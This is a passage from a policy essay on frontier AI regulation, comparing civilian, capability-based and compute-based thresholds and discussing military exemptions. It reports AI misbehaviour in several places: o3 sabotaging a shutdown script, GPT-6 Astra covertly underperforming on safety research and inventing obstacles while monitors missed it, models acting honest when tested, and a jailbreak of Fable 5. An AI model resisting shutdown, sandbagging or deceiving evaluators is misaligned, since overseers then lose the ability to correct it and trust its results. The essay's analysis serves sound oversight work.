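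Developing AI faster would not address misalignment. Dodge and Hochberg themselves cite an experiment in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a script for shutting it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when it was instructed to allow the shutdown. Such a fault would be as dangerous in an American model as in a Chinese one. The history they recount is a good reason not to trust a rival's unverified promise, but it doesn't show that a country is safer without rules for its own developers.

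### Whether civilian standards reach armed forces

Trager and colleagues expect civilian standards to influence armed forces in three ways. They buy civilian technology, so armed forces would get safer products. Civilian standards could become the level of safety people expect of military AI. And regulators could learn monitoring techniques from civilian AI and adapt them for military use.

The most convincing argument for regulating civilian AI first is that it benefits the military too. The Pentagon now uses commercial models, so it benefits when a company has to correct a fault during training. The argument does not extend to protections that a company adds after training, since a military version such as Claude Gov may come without them.

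The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop its limits on use counts against the idea that armies will feel bound by civilian expectations. Lax military standards can also spread to civilian industries. The hope that militaries will adopt civilian monitoring techniques is reasonable but untested. Civilian researchers have developed useful tests for misbehaving agents, and a defence ministry could adopt them, but it is not required to.

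### Moving a project under defence authority

The most practical objection to a civilian regime is that a government could take a project out of it. Suppose a regulator finds that a company's new model evades monitoring, and refuses to license a larger version. The government wants the larger model anyway, so the defence ministry signs a contract, puts an official in charge and moves the work to a secure site. The engineers, chips and training method stay the same, but the state now directs the project for a military purpose, so it is no longer civilian under Trager and colleagues' definition.

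Rules for other dangerous technologies already contain similar gaps. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite national laws that ban research on biological and chemical weapons unless the government does it to develop countermeasures. They add that national standards are hard to enforce against secretive defence establishments.

Most companies would have good reasons not to relabel their work as military. Their staff would need security clearances, their investors expect revenue from civilian customers, and the civilian rules would apply again if a company later sold the model to the public. These obstacles make it unlikely that a whole industry would do so, but they offer less protection against a government that wants to move one especially dangerous training run and is willing to pay for it.

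If Chinese companies stopped training large models, American officials could not tell whether China had become more cautious or had moved the work to the army. China would have the same doubt about the United States, and each country might speed up its own military projects in response. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that without early agreements against secrecy, countries may be unable to trust each other not to run hidden AI projects. It raises the idea of banning data centres in bunkers or on submarines.

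Countries would suspect each other even without civilian rules, but a civilian-only regime adds a reason to hide work that a company might otherwise have done openly.

The proposal contains a partial remedy. If data centres had to account for their chips, a large transfer to a defence ministry would leave a gap in the records. If 100,000 of a country's one million registered advanced chips left the register for military use, other members would know that up to a tenth of its registered computing power was gone from the register, but not what the ministry was doing with it. Trager and colleagues suggest that such records could later help governments regulate non-civilian AI. A duty to report each transfer would make the records more useful.

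### When a partial regime beats none

Another objection is that a training run is equally dangerous whoever conducts it, which is why some draft treaties bind every developer. An army might even accept more risk than a company would. Trager and colleagues recall that the first nuclear test went ahead even though Manhattan Project scientists believed there was a small chance it would ignite the atmosphere.

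The usual reply is that a partial regime is better than none. If companies conduct most of the dangerous runs, making those runs safer reduces the total risk even if military runs don't change. This is right as long as the rules don't push too many projects into the military.

Regulating civilian AI first reduces risk only if few training runs move to the military as a result. Suppose, hypothetically, that there are ten risky training runs a year, nine at companies and one at a defence ministry. Each company run has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident, or 1% under civilian rules. The ministry's run has a 4% chance, because secrecy hides mistakes. The expected number of accidents is 0.22 a year without rules and 0.13 with rules for companies. Each run that moves from a company to the ministry adds 0.03, so three transfers cancel the benefit, and a fourth makes the expected number of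 accidents higher than it would be without rules.

Nobody knows how many training runs would move from companies to the military under civilian rules, or how risky they would be there. If a military run were no riskier than an unregulated company run, such moves could reduce the benefit of the rules but never make things worse than having none. Because companies now do so much of the training and have so many reasons to keep it private, regulating only civilian AI would probably help.

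A civilian-first regime might also grow over time. The IAEA began work in 1957, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty reinforced the agency about a decade later. But the civilian rules for nuclear inspections and for aviation under the Chicago Convention grew stronger without ever extending to the armed forces of the major powers.

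### Civilian first or civilian only

"Civilian first" is a plan in which governments regulate companies now, because they can, and bring in military AI later or through separate talks. "Civilian only" is the principle that rules on frontier AI should never apply to armed forces. The two would look identical in their first year, but the objections affect them differently.

| Objection | Civilian first | Civilian only |
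|---|---|---|
| A government can relabel a project as military | A temporary gap, smaller if governments must report transfers | A permanent gap |
| Rivals will suspect hidden projects | Talks on military AI could reduce the suspicion | The rules offer no way to reduce it |
| A training run is equally dangerous whoever conducts it | A reason to keep the delay short | A reason to reject the principle |
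| Major powers rarely limit important weapons | The military stage may never come | No effect, since no military stage is planned |
| China would cheat | Applies to any treaty with China, but not to domestic rules | The same |

Trager and colleagues favour regulating civilian AI first. They call regulating military AI urgent and want governments to pursue it "in parallel", though they expect it to need different agreements. But they set no date or condition for bringing military projects under any rules.

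That omission matters because their third reason works against their plan. If arms control usually fails, governments that start with civilian AI may never regulate military AI, even though no one decided to exempt it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chicago Convention suggest this is realistic.

A government can reduce that danger without a treaty. It can write an expiry date into the military exemption, so that keeping the exemption requires a new decision. It can also require its defence ministry to run the civilian safety tests on any frontier model the ministry trains or takes over. Neither step limits what the armed forces may build, so the poor record of arms control is a weak argument against them.

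## Drawing the line at dangerous capabilities

If a government moves a training run from a company to its defence ministry, the run's legal label changes, but a rule based on the model's abilities would still apply because those abilities stay the same. A dangerous capability is one that could cause mass harm if someone misused the model or nobody could control it, whoever holds the model. Examples include guiding a novice through making a pathogen and breaking into well-defended computers. A designation is a decision by a company or government that a model falls into a category with extra duties.

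In principle, a rule based on dangerous capabilities needs no definition of military AI, but the existing versions were written with companies in mind. When the US government restricted two commercial models in June 2026 because of their capabilities, it relied on a regulation about foreign military intelligence.

### How a designation works

A full designation process has seven steps:

1. Choose a harm, such as an epidemic that somebody starts on purpose.
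2. Describe the ability that would enable it. For the epidemic, this might be advice good enough for a biology student to produce a known virus.
3. Set a threshold for how much of that ability is too much. Developers usually write it in words and then pick test scores to stand for it.
4. Test the model at full strength. Testers switch off its safeguards and give it tools, time and several versions of each request, because a determined attacker would do the same.
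5. Decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. Somebody has to make this judgment, and test results are often unclear.
6. Attach duties, such as filters on dangerous requests, protection against theft, a limited list of users or a ban on release.
7. Review the decision when the model, its tools or the threats change.

Each of the three leading American developers has such a framework, and the EU's code of practice asks its signatories to write one. The table gives one threshold from each, as worded in 2025. The companies revise these documents often.

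| Framework | Harm | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | The model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use them | Stronger safeguards against misuse and theft |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Cyberattacks, at the "Critical" level | With tools but no human help, the model can write "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended systems | Safeguards during development as well as at release |
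| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Protection against theft, and a reasoned case for safety before release |
| EU code of practice | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents | Developers set their own levels for risks such as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers | Release only if the developer judges the risk acceptable, with a report to the EU's AI Office |

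A zero-day exploit is code that attacks a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

None of these thresholds depends on whether the user is a soldier. Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe the possible attacker by training or resources, and their descriptions could fit a conscript or a student. The frameworks' limited scope leaves a gap for armed forces. A company's policy binds only that company, so it would not apply to a defence ministry that trained its own model. The EU code supports the AI Act, which exempts exclusively military systems.

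The EU code is more specific about testing than about thresholds. Under the code, developers should draw out a model's full abilities, guard against models that deliberately underperform on tests, and in many cases bring in independent evaluators.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes how the company decided whether its new flagship model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI tested the model on Firefox and on Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser. The model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble them into a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI decided that the model was below Critical.

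OpenAI added precautions anyway. It trained the model to refuse forbidden requests and ran classifiers, smaller AI systems that check the model's output as it appears. In riskier cases, the system can pause an answer while a larger model reads the whole conversation. OpenAI also reviewed suspicious accounts and released the model in stages. It explained that "benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way a model may be used", or how people might combine it with other tools. The company kept testing during the preview and adds newly found weaknesses to its regular tests.

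That caution was sensible because the Critical threshold is defined by what a model can do alone. A model below it might still give a military cyber unit a large advantage, because the unit has experts who can finish a partial attack that a novice might not be able to complete. So even a threshold that ignores the user's identity rests on assumptions about the user's skill.

### The American definition of 2023

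The United States previously had an official category for AI models with dangerous capabilities, the "dual-use foundation model," which President Biden's Executive Order 14110 defined in October 2023. It covered broadly useful models that had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training) and that performed very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with safeguards still counted, because someone might remove them.

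The order's immediate duties depended instead on how much computation was used to train a model. Until officials could write a better test, companies had to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that officials were worried about effects but regulated an input. That describes the reporting duty fairly, but it describes the order's definition less fairly, since the definition mentioned dangerous tasks. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

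### The executive order of June 2026

Trump returned to drawing the line at capabilities 16 months later. In April 2026 Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that designation after consulting other officials.

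Under a voluntary scheme, developers can then ask whether an unfinished model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls a government benchmark a sturdier foundation for reviewing models than Biden's order. Measuring a dangerous ability directly should be better than guessing at it from a model's size, provided the measurement is good. But this benchmark covers only hacking, so the ability to help someone start an epidemic, or a pattern of escaping its operators' control, would not qualify a model for review.

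The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes a continuing shift from AI safety towards security against threats such as cyberattacks. It also identifies three possible gaps: developers may decline to take part, officials may define covered models too narrowly, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

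The order only partly crosses the civil-military line. The NSA belongs to the Pentagon, so a military agency now assesses commercial products. But the 30-day review takes place before a model's release to partners, so it might never apply to a model that a company built solely for the armed forces. According to the Congressional Research Service, Trump told national security agencies in a separate memorandum on 5 June to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The agencies must ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable.

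### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

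Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either version, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the exercise with eight other models. All eight, including much weaker models and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could write the same demonstration. If Anthropic's result is right, attackers could still get the capabilities that were withdrawn from other models.

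Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the report, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position, according to Reuters. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would essentially halt all new frontier releases if the same standard applied to everyone.

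The government had a case for acting quickly. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that if users could easily get past Fable's safeguards, the model could pose the kind of risk that would prompt government intervention in other technologies. The public version contained the same model as Mythos 5, and three days after release nobody could rule out a broader jailbreak. None had turned up by the end of June. An order limited to the risk, with a deadline for tests, would have met this concern with much less disruption.

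The legal basis came from the civil-military distinction. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited the danger that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses by people from certain listed countries, yet applied it to nearly all foreigners. As a result, a Canadian hospital lost access along with any Chinese intelligence service. Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

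He also invoked a 2018 law on emerging technologies, which one export control expert told Reuters the department had never used in this way. It isn't clear that the law covers an online model, because users receive answers to their prompts but never the model itself. The government may reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. According to the Harvard essay, that argument is hard to reconcile with earlier rules, under which potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it. A legal technology company sued on 23 June.

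Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic reports that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the outcome "a fragile truce".

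The government had a harm in mind and a duty to impose, but it had done little of what the seven steps require in between. The letter set no threshold, and officials had not finished the benchmark that Trump had ordered ten days earlier. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

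### GPT-5.6 and de facto licensing

While the controls on Anthropic were still in place, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and began the limited preview on 26 June, but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default". OpenAI's own test had rated the model below Critical, so the company's rating did not determine what it could release.

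The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In it, Adam Conner argues that the administration's steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did, because a company that has watched the government shut down a competitor's model will not treat a request as optional. Conner made the case again in October in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), on the legal site Lawfare. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion on the day of OpenAI's preview, and called the system "involuntary".

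The White House rejects this description. One official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The same report cites two people who said the government had begun choosing which companies could use the newest models early, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves.

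Conner is right about the effect, but the system was less orderly than "licensing" suggests. A company applying for a licence can normally read the standard, submit evidence and appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls this system "the worst version" of licensing because officials acted after release and without an agreed threshold. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law.

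The framework officials completed in August did not provide a public standard. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. It leaves out open models, whose files anyone can download, although The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported a day later that officials were considering adding them.

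The administration decided not to publish the framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) found that the public and much of the industry did not know which models were covered, what the thresholds were, or who the trusted partners would be. The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the full text under freedom of information law (*Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026), but the text was still secret when Conner wrote in October.

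Some secrecy is reasonable, since a developer who knows the exact test questions could train a model to do well or badly on them. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes keeping the tests classified and publishing a simpler screen, based on capability or computing power, so that developers at least know whether they face a review.

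### Abilities that tests miss

The American dispute was mostly about process, and a better law could fix much of it, but testing has problems that a law can't fix. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task clearly has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't find the right way to ask.

Test results depend heavily on the effort put into them. All three GPT-5.6 models scored much higher on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, when OpenAI let them reason for longer. A tester with a week and a small budget may therefore record a lower score than an intelligence agency could get from the same model. Few outside testers could afford to match OpenAI's automated search for general ways around the safeguards, which took more than 700,000 hours of chip time, or about 80 years on a single chip.

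Long tasks can reveal problems that short tests do not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal trial of a model that could work for long periods. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access.

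That episode is also the best reply to the objection. Developers can set the warning threshold well below the dangerous level, release a model in stages and learn from what goes wrong. This works when early failures are small and reversible. It is less reassuring for biological weapons, because the first visible failure might be an outbreak.

A capability test can also fail to detect misalignment, which depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. In AISI's simulations, Mythos 5 attacked outsiders far more often than the newer Opus 5.5, and a higher hacking score would not have predicted that difference. The EU code allows developers to include such tendencies in their thresholds, while the American benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. Designating models by capability therefore works better for the risk that they help with weapons than for misalignment, unless it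 is combined with tests of behaviour.

### Models that underperform

Testing also assumes the model is trying. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports evidence against this assumption. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without admitting it, and staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks under two descriptions. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was described as advancing AI capabilities, but about 10% when it was described as safety research.

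The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. In Astra, the gap grew during reinforcement learning and was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, though OpenAI did not find the exact cause. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. OpenAI accepts that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors.

A drop of this size could change a designation. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at a score of 15% on some dangerous task. A model that scores 16% at full effort would exceed the threshold, but it would pass if it held back as much as Astra did and scored 10%. To catch such models, the developer would have to lower the threshold to about 9%, which would also flag models that score between 9% and 15% without holding back.

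OpenAI's experiment shows that the stated reason for a task can change how well a model does it, though it didn't test for dangerous capabilities and doesn't show that Astra hid any. A model reluctant to do weapons research might do poorly on a weapons test for reasons its developers would approve of, leading them to underestimate what it could do for someone who overcame that reluctance.

Researchers already knew about the general problem. In earlier work with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, described by The Decoder, they measured "covert actions" such as lying, breaking rules and underperforming on tests, and tried to reduce them by training models to reason explicitly about written rules against deception. That training may help, but a model could also learn to look honest when it suspects a test.

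Testers can also describe the same task in several ways and compare the scores, as OpenAI did. Or they can train a copy of the model on correct solutions, because a model that is withholding an ability should recover it faster than one that has to learn it. Both methods are slower, and a 30-day review leaves little time for them.

A defence ministry would also have a practical reason to want this test, even if no rule required it. If a model puts less effort into tasks it has doubts about, a commander could mistake a deliberate failure for a technical limit.

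### Changes after the test

A designation describes a model as it was when tested. A customer can later fine-tune the model, connect it to new tools or remove its safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show how much safeguards alone can change what a user gets from the same underlying model.

Biden's definition was right to classify a model by what someone could easily turn it into. This means testing the model with its safeguards off and after some extra training. It also puts both versions of Anthropic's model in the same category, but a regulator could still set different duties for each, letting the public use the filtered version and requiring vetted users and activity logs for the other.

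Nobody can foresee every modification, so large changes to a model should require a new test, and whoever makes the change should have to arrange that test. If a ministry's contractor trains the model further on military data, the contractor or the ministry knows, but the original developer may not. An exemption for military systems removes this duty where the model is most likely to differ from the version that passed.

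Open models are harder to deal with because neither a company nor a government can withdraw the files once people have downloaded them. The only useful test therefore comes before release. This makes the American framework's exclusion of open models hard to defend on grounds of risk, although including them would have required a promise that officials could not keep. Kimi K2.7's result in Anthropic's tests shows how little one government can achieve alone when a foreign company has a model with the same ability.

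### Disputed thresholds

Words such as "significantly" and "severe" leave room for disagreement. Gupta and Reddie argue that American policy has been unstable partly because there is no agreed definition of the harm. Officials could cite industrial competitiveness to justify dropping or loosening limits on chips and computing power, because nobody had specified what the limits were supposed to prevent.

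One proposal would define AI weaponisation as either intentionally using an AI system to cause harm or gain a "decisive asymmetric advantage in conflict", or building one with the "objective immediate capability" to do so. Serious help towards such effects would also count. Under the capability test, the definition would cover a model that can design new pathogens, whatever its developer intended, but not a crop-monitoring model that needed extensive retraining to find military targets. Regulators would measure these capabilities with continually updated benchmarks.

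This definition rightly does not depend on model size. Gupta and Reddie cite Ukraine's use of small models, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on modest battlefield hardware. But a definition broad enough to include those systems also covers much ordinary military equipment, and "decisive" is no easier to measure than "significantly". A purpose test already identifies a small model that guides a drone to its target. For frontier AI, a short list of specific abilities, each with its own test, would leave less room for dispute.

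Even then, companies can interpret their own thresholds in different ways. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, which applies whether the company observes the speed-up or expects it. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed from current models.

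Basing a designation on a forecast is unusual but prudent in this case, since a developer that waits for proof of very fast progress has less time to react. However, outsiders have almost no way to check such a designation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published five days earlier, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

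A threshold can be useful even when people disagree about it. Speed limits are also somewhat arbitrary, but drivers know what they are. The stronger objection is to thresholds that are vague, secret or easy for the interested party to move. Publishing the definition and the reasons for each decision would address much of that objection.

### Companies and governments as graders

Most designations so far are companies' judgments of their own products. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest* reports that OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decided in 2025 that neither o3 nor o4-mini was a high-risk model, although outside testers had documented deception and sabotage by o3. The decision may have been correct, because those testers also concluded that o3 did not pursue harmful goals on its own. But OpenAI had built the model and written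 the threshold, and it stood to gain from the release.

Companies can also change the duties. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, The Next Web reported. A competitor's behaviour may be an understandable reason for such a change, but the public cannot rely on a duty that a company can remove by itself.

The one real advantage of self-grading is that developers have the best access to their models and can test them months before anyone else. Outsiders can check that work without replacing it, as METR did at Anthropic and as government testers did with Fable 5's safeguards. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would give authority to the Commerce Department and independent auditors. The bill's sponsors argue that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus", according to *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (Kristoffersen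 and Fidler, 2026).

Government graders also have interests. The NSA decides which models count as covered, and reportedly uses Mythos. It could restrict the public's version of a model for good reasons and still be lenient about its own. Publishing reviews of models would help, but officials told CAISI to stop doing so while agencies carried out the June order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court.

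Those remedies suit commercial models better than classified ones, whose test results may have to stay secret. Inspectors with security clearance could report on classified models to a legislative committee instead, but the inspectors would need to work for an agency that does not use those models.

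## Drawing the line at scale

Nobody can test a model for dangerous capabilities before it exists. A rule based on scale can apply earlier, because a developer has to plan how much computing power to use before training begins. The usual measure of scale is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

### Estimating training compute

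For a language model, a common approximation is:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text, usually words or parts of words, that a model learns from. For each token, the computer performs two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust the parameters, which takes about four more operations for each one.

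A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The data centre in the earlier inspection example, with 10,000 chips busy 40% of the time, would finish in about 52 days.

Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction goes into the formula. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The formula covers only the first stage of training, and reinforcement learning adds more compute.

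Suppose a drone maker trains a model with 10 million parameters to recognise tanks. It cuts each of a million photographs into 1,000 patches, which serve as tokens, and trains on the whole set 100 times. Training therefore processes 10¹¹ tokens and takes 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, could do this in under four hours at half its rated speed. The general-purpose model needs three million times as much computation.

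A threshold between these two numbers covers the general-purpose model but not the weapon component. That is mostly the right result for the catastrophic risks at issue. The weapon component might misidentify a bus as a tank and get people killed, but it cannot deceive its operators or explain how to grow a virus.

### Thresholds in current law

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat training compute of 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided that it can do a wide range of tasks and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025) notes that a model trained with less compute may qualify if it shows "significant generality", which the guidelines do not define. It adds that a weather model would probably not qualify.

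The second threshold is higher, at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than this has "high impact capabilities", and its developer must then meet the Act's extra duties on catastrophic risk. The 200-billion-parameter model would exceed this threshold by 80%. The Commission can change the number as algorithms and hardware improve.

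California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later fine-tuning. The same 200-billion-parameter model would take less than a fifth of that. Some duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

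None of these thresholds depends on a model's purpose, but armed forces fall outside all of them for other reasons. The EU exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, whatever their size. American states cannot regulate the Pentagon directly. A defence ministry has a budget rather than revenue, so a revenue test excludes it even without an exemption clause.

### Whether treaty proposals bind armed forces

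A treaty binds governments, so it can cover armed forces, unlike a Californian law. Treaty proposals also tend to use lower compute thresholds. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP in earlier proposals, then drafted their own treaty. The table compares their treaty with a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, and a plan by Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge.

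| Proposal | Threshold | What happens above it | Does it bind armed forces? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring above the first, a ban above the second | Yes |
| Belfield's International AI Agency | About 10²⁶ FLOP | Risk assessment and tests, enforced through access to chips | He does not say |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | National safety institutes would set it | Audits, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | "Ideally" |

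MIRI's version is the strictest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bans training above a tenth of the EU's threshold, which about 30 models had already passed by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. The draft caps further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP. Each government promises neither to conduct nor to permit forbidden training, and there is no military exemption.

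Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that the government declares to an international body. Running at half their rated speed, 16 of these chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated monitoring and admit foreign inspectors less often, but they would still have to show that they were not doing forbidden training.

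Suppose a defence ministry's contractor trains the 200-billion-parameter model further on 10 billion tokens of military documents. That takes 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, just over the monitoring threshold. The ministry would have to give the international body supervised access to the code and all the data, then wait for written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site. Neither country's armed forces seem likely to agree to this. Meanwhile, the drone maker could train its tank-recognition model without telling anyone. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and suggest starting with smaller steps, such as advance notice of large training runs.

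In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield proposes an agency to set safety standards and monitor compliance, backed by a Secure Chips Agreement. Only countries that met the standards could import large quantities of the most advanced AI chips. These make up less than one in 400,000 of all chips, so the controls would affect almost no other electronics.

The wording of Belfield's plan suggests that it would judge frontier AI by its safety rather than its purpose. His agency would ensure that nobody develops or deploys frontier AI in an "unsafe or insecure manner", whereas the IAEA guards against military use of its help. But he does not say whether a government would have to open its military data centres. The penalty would also be weak against the United States and its allies, which control the chip supply, and he expects China to be outside the agency.

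The Conditional AI Safety Treaty comes closest to rejecting the civil-military line outright. It "would ideally apply" to models that companies or governments develop, for civilian or military use. Scholefield and colleagues also reject the exemption that some other proposals give to an international research laboratory. But the word "ideally" leaves negotiators room to give up coverage of military models. Auditors with security clearance could examine classified models, but probably only their own country's, so rivals would have to trust each other's results.

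### What a number does well

Recitals in the AI Act, discussed by the law firm Pinsent Masons, explain that training takes considerable planning, so developers should know before they finish that a model will cross the compute threshold. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. If officials wait for test results, someone may steal the model before they act.

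Scale is also easier to measure than purpose, since an inspector can estimate the size of a training run from the chips and electricity it uses. That size is the same whether a government labels the project civilian or military.

Numerical limits have bound armed forces directly before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships and required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of them. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. But a given amount of training compute produces more capable models each year, whereas a kiloton always does the same damage.

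### Better algorithms

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP now would take about 1.2 × 10²³ in four years, and less than MIRI's monitoring threshold of 10²² in a little over six. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

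Regulators can revise the threshold, but they first have to decide whether to raise or lower it. Belfield expects it to rise over time so that it covers only a few of the newest models, which makes sense if the aim is to watch the frontier. If the aim is to keep a particular ability out of reach, such as expert help with a pathogen, the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient, so a single threshold cannot serve both aims for long.

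MIRI's answer is for governments to ban or monitor research on better training methods and more efficient AI chips. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers to check compliance. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research, though they concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Restricting it would also weaken the main advantage of drawing the line at scale, because inspectors could not track ideas in a ministry's classified laboratories the way they can count its chips.

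### Computation at the time of use

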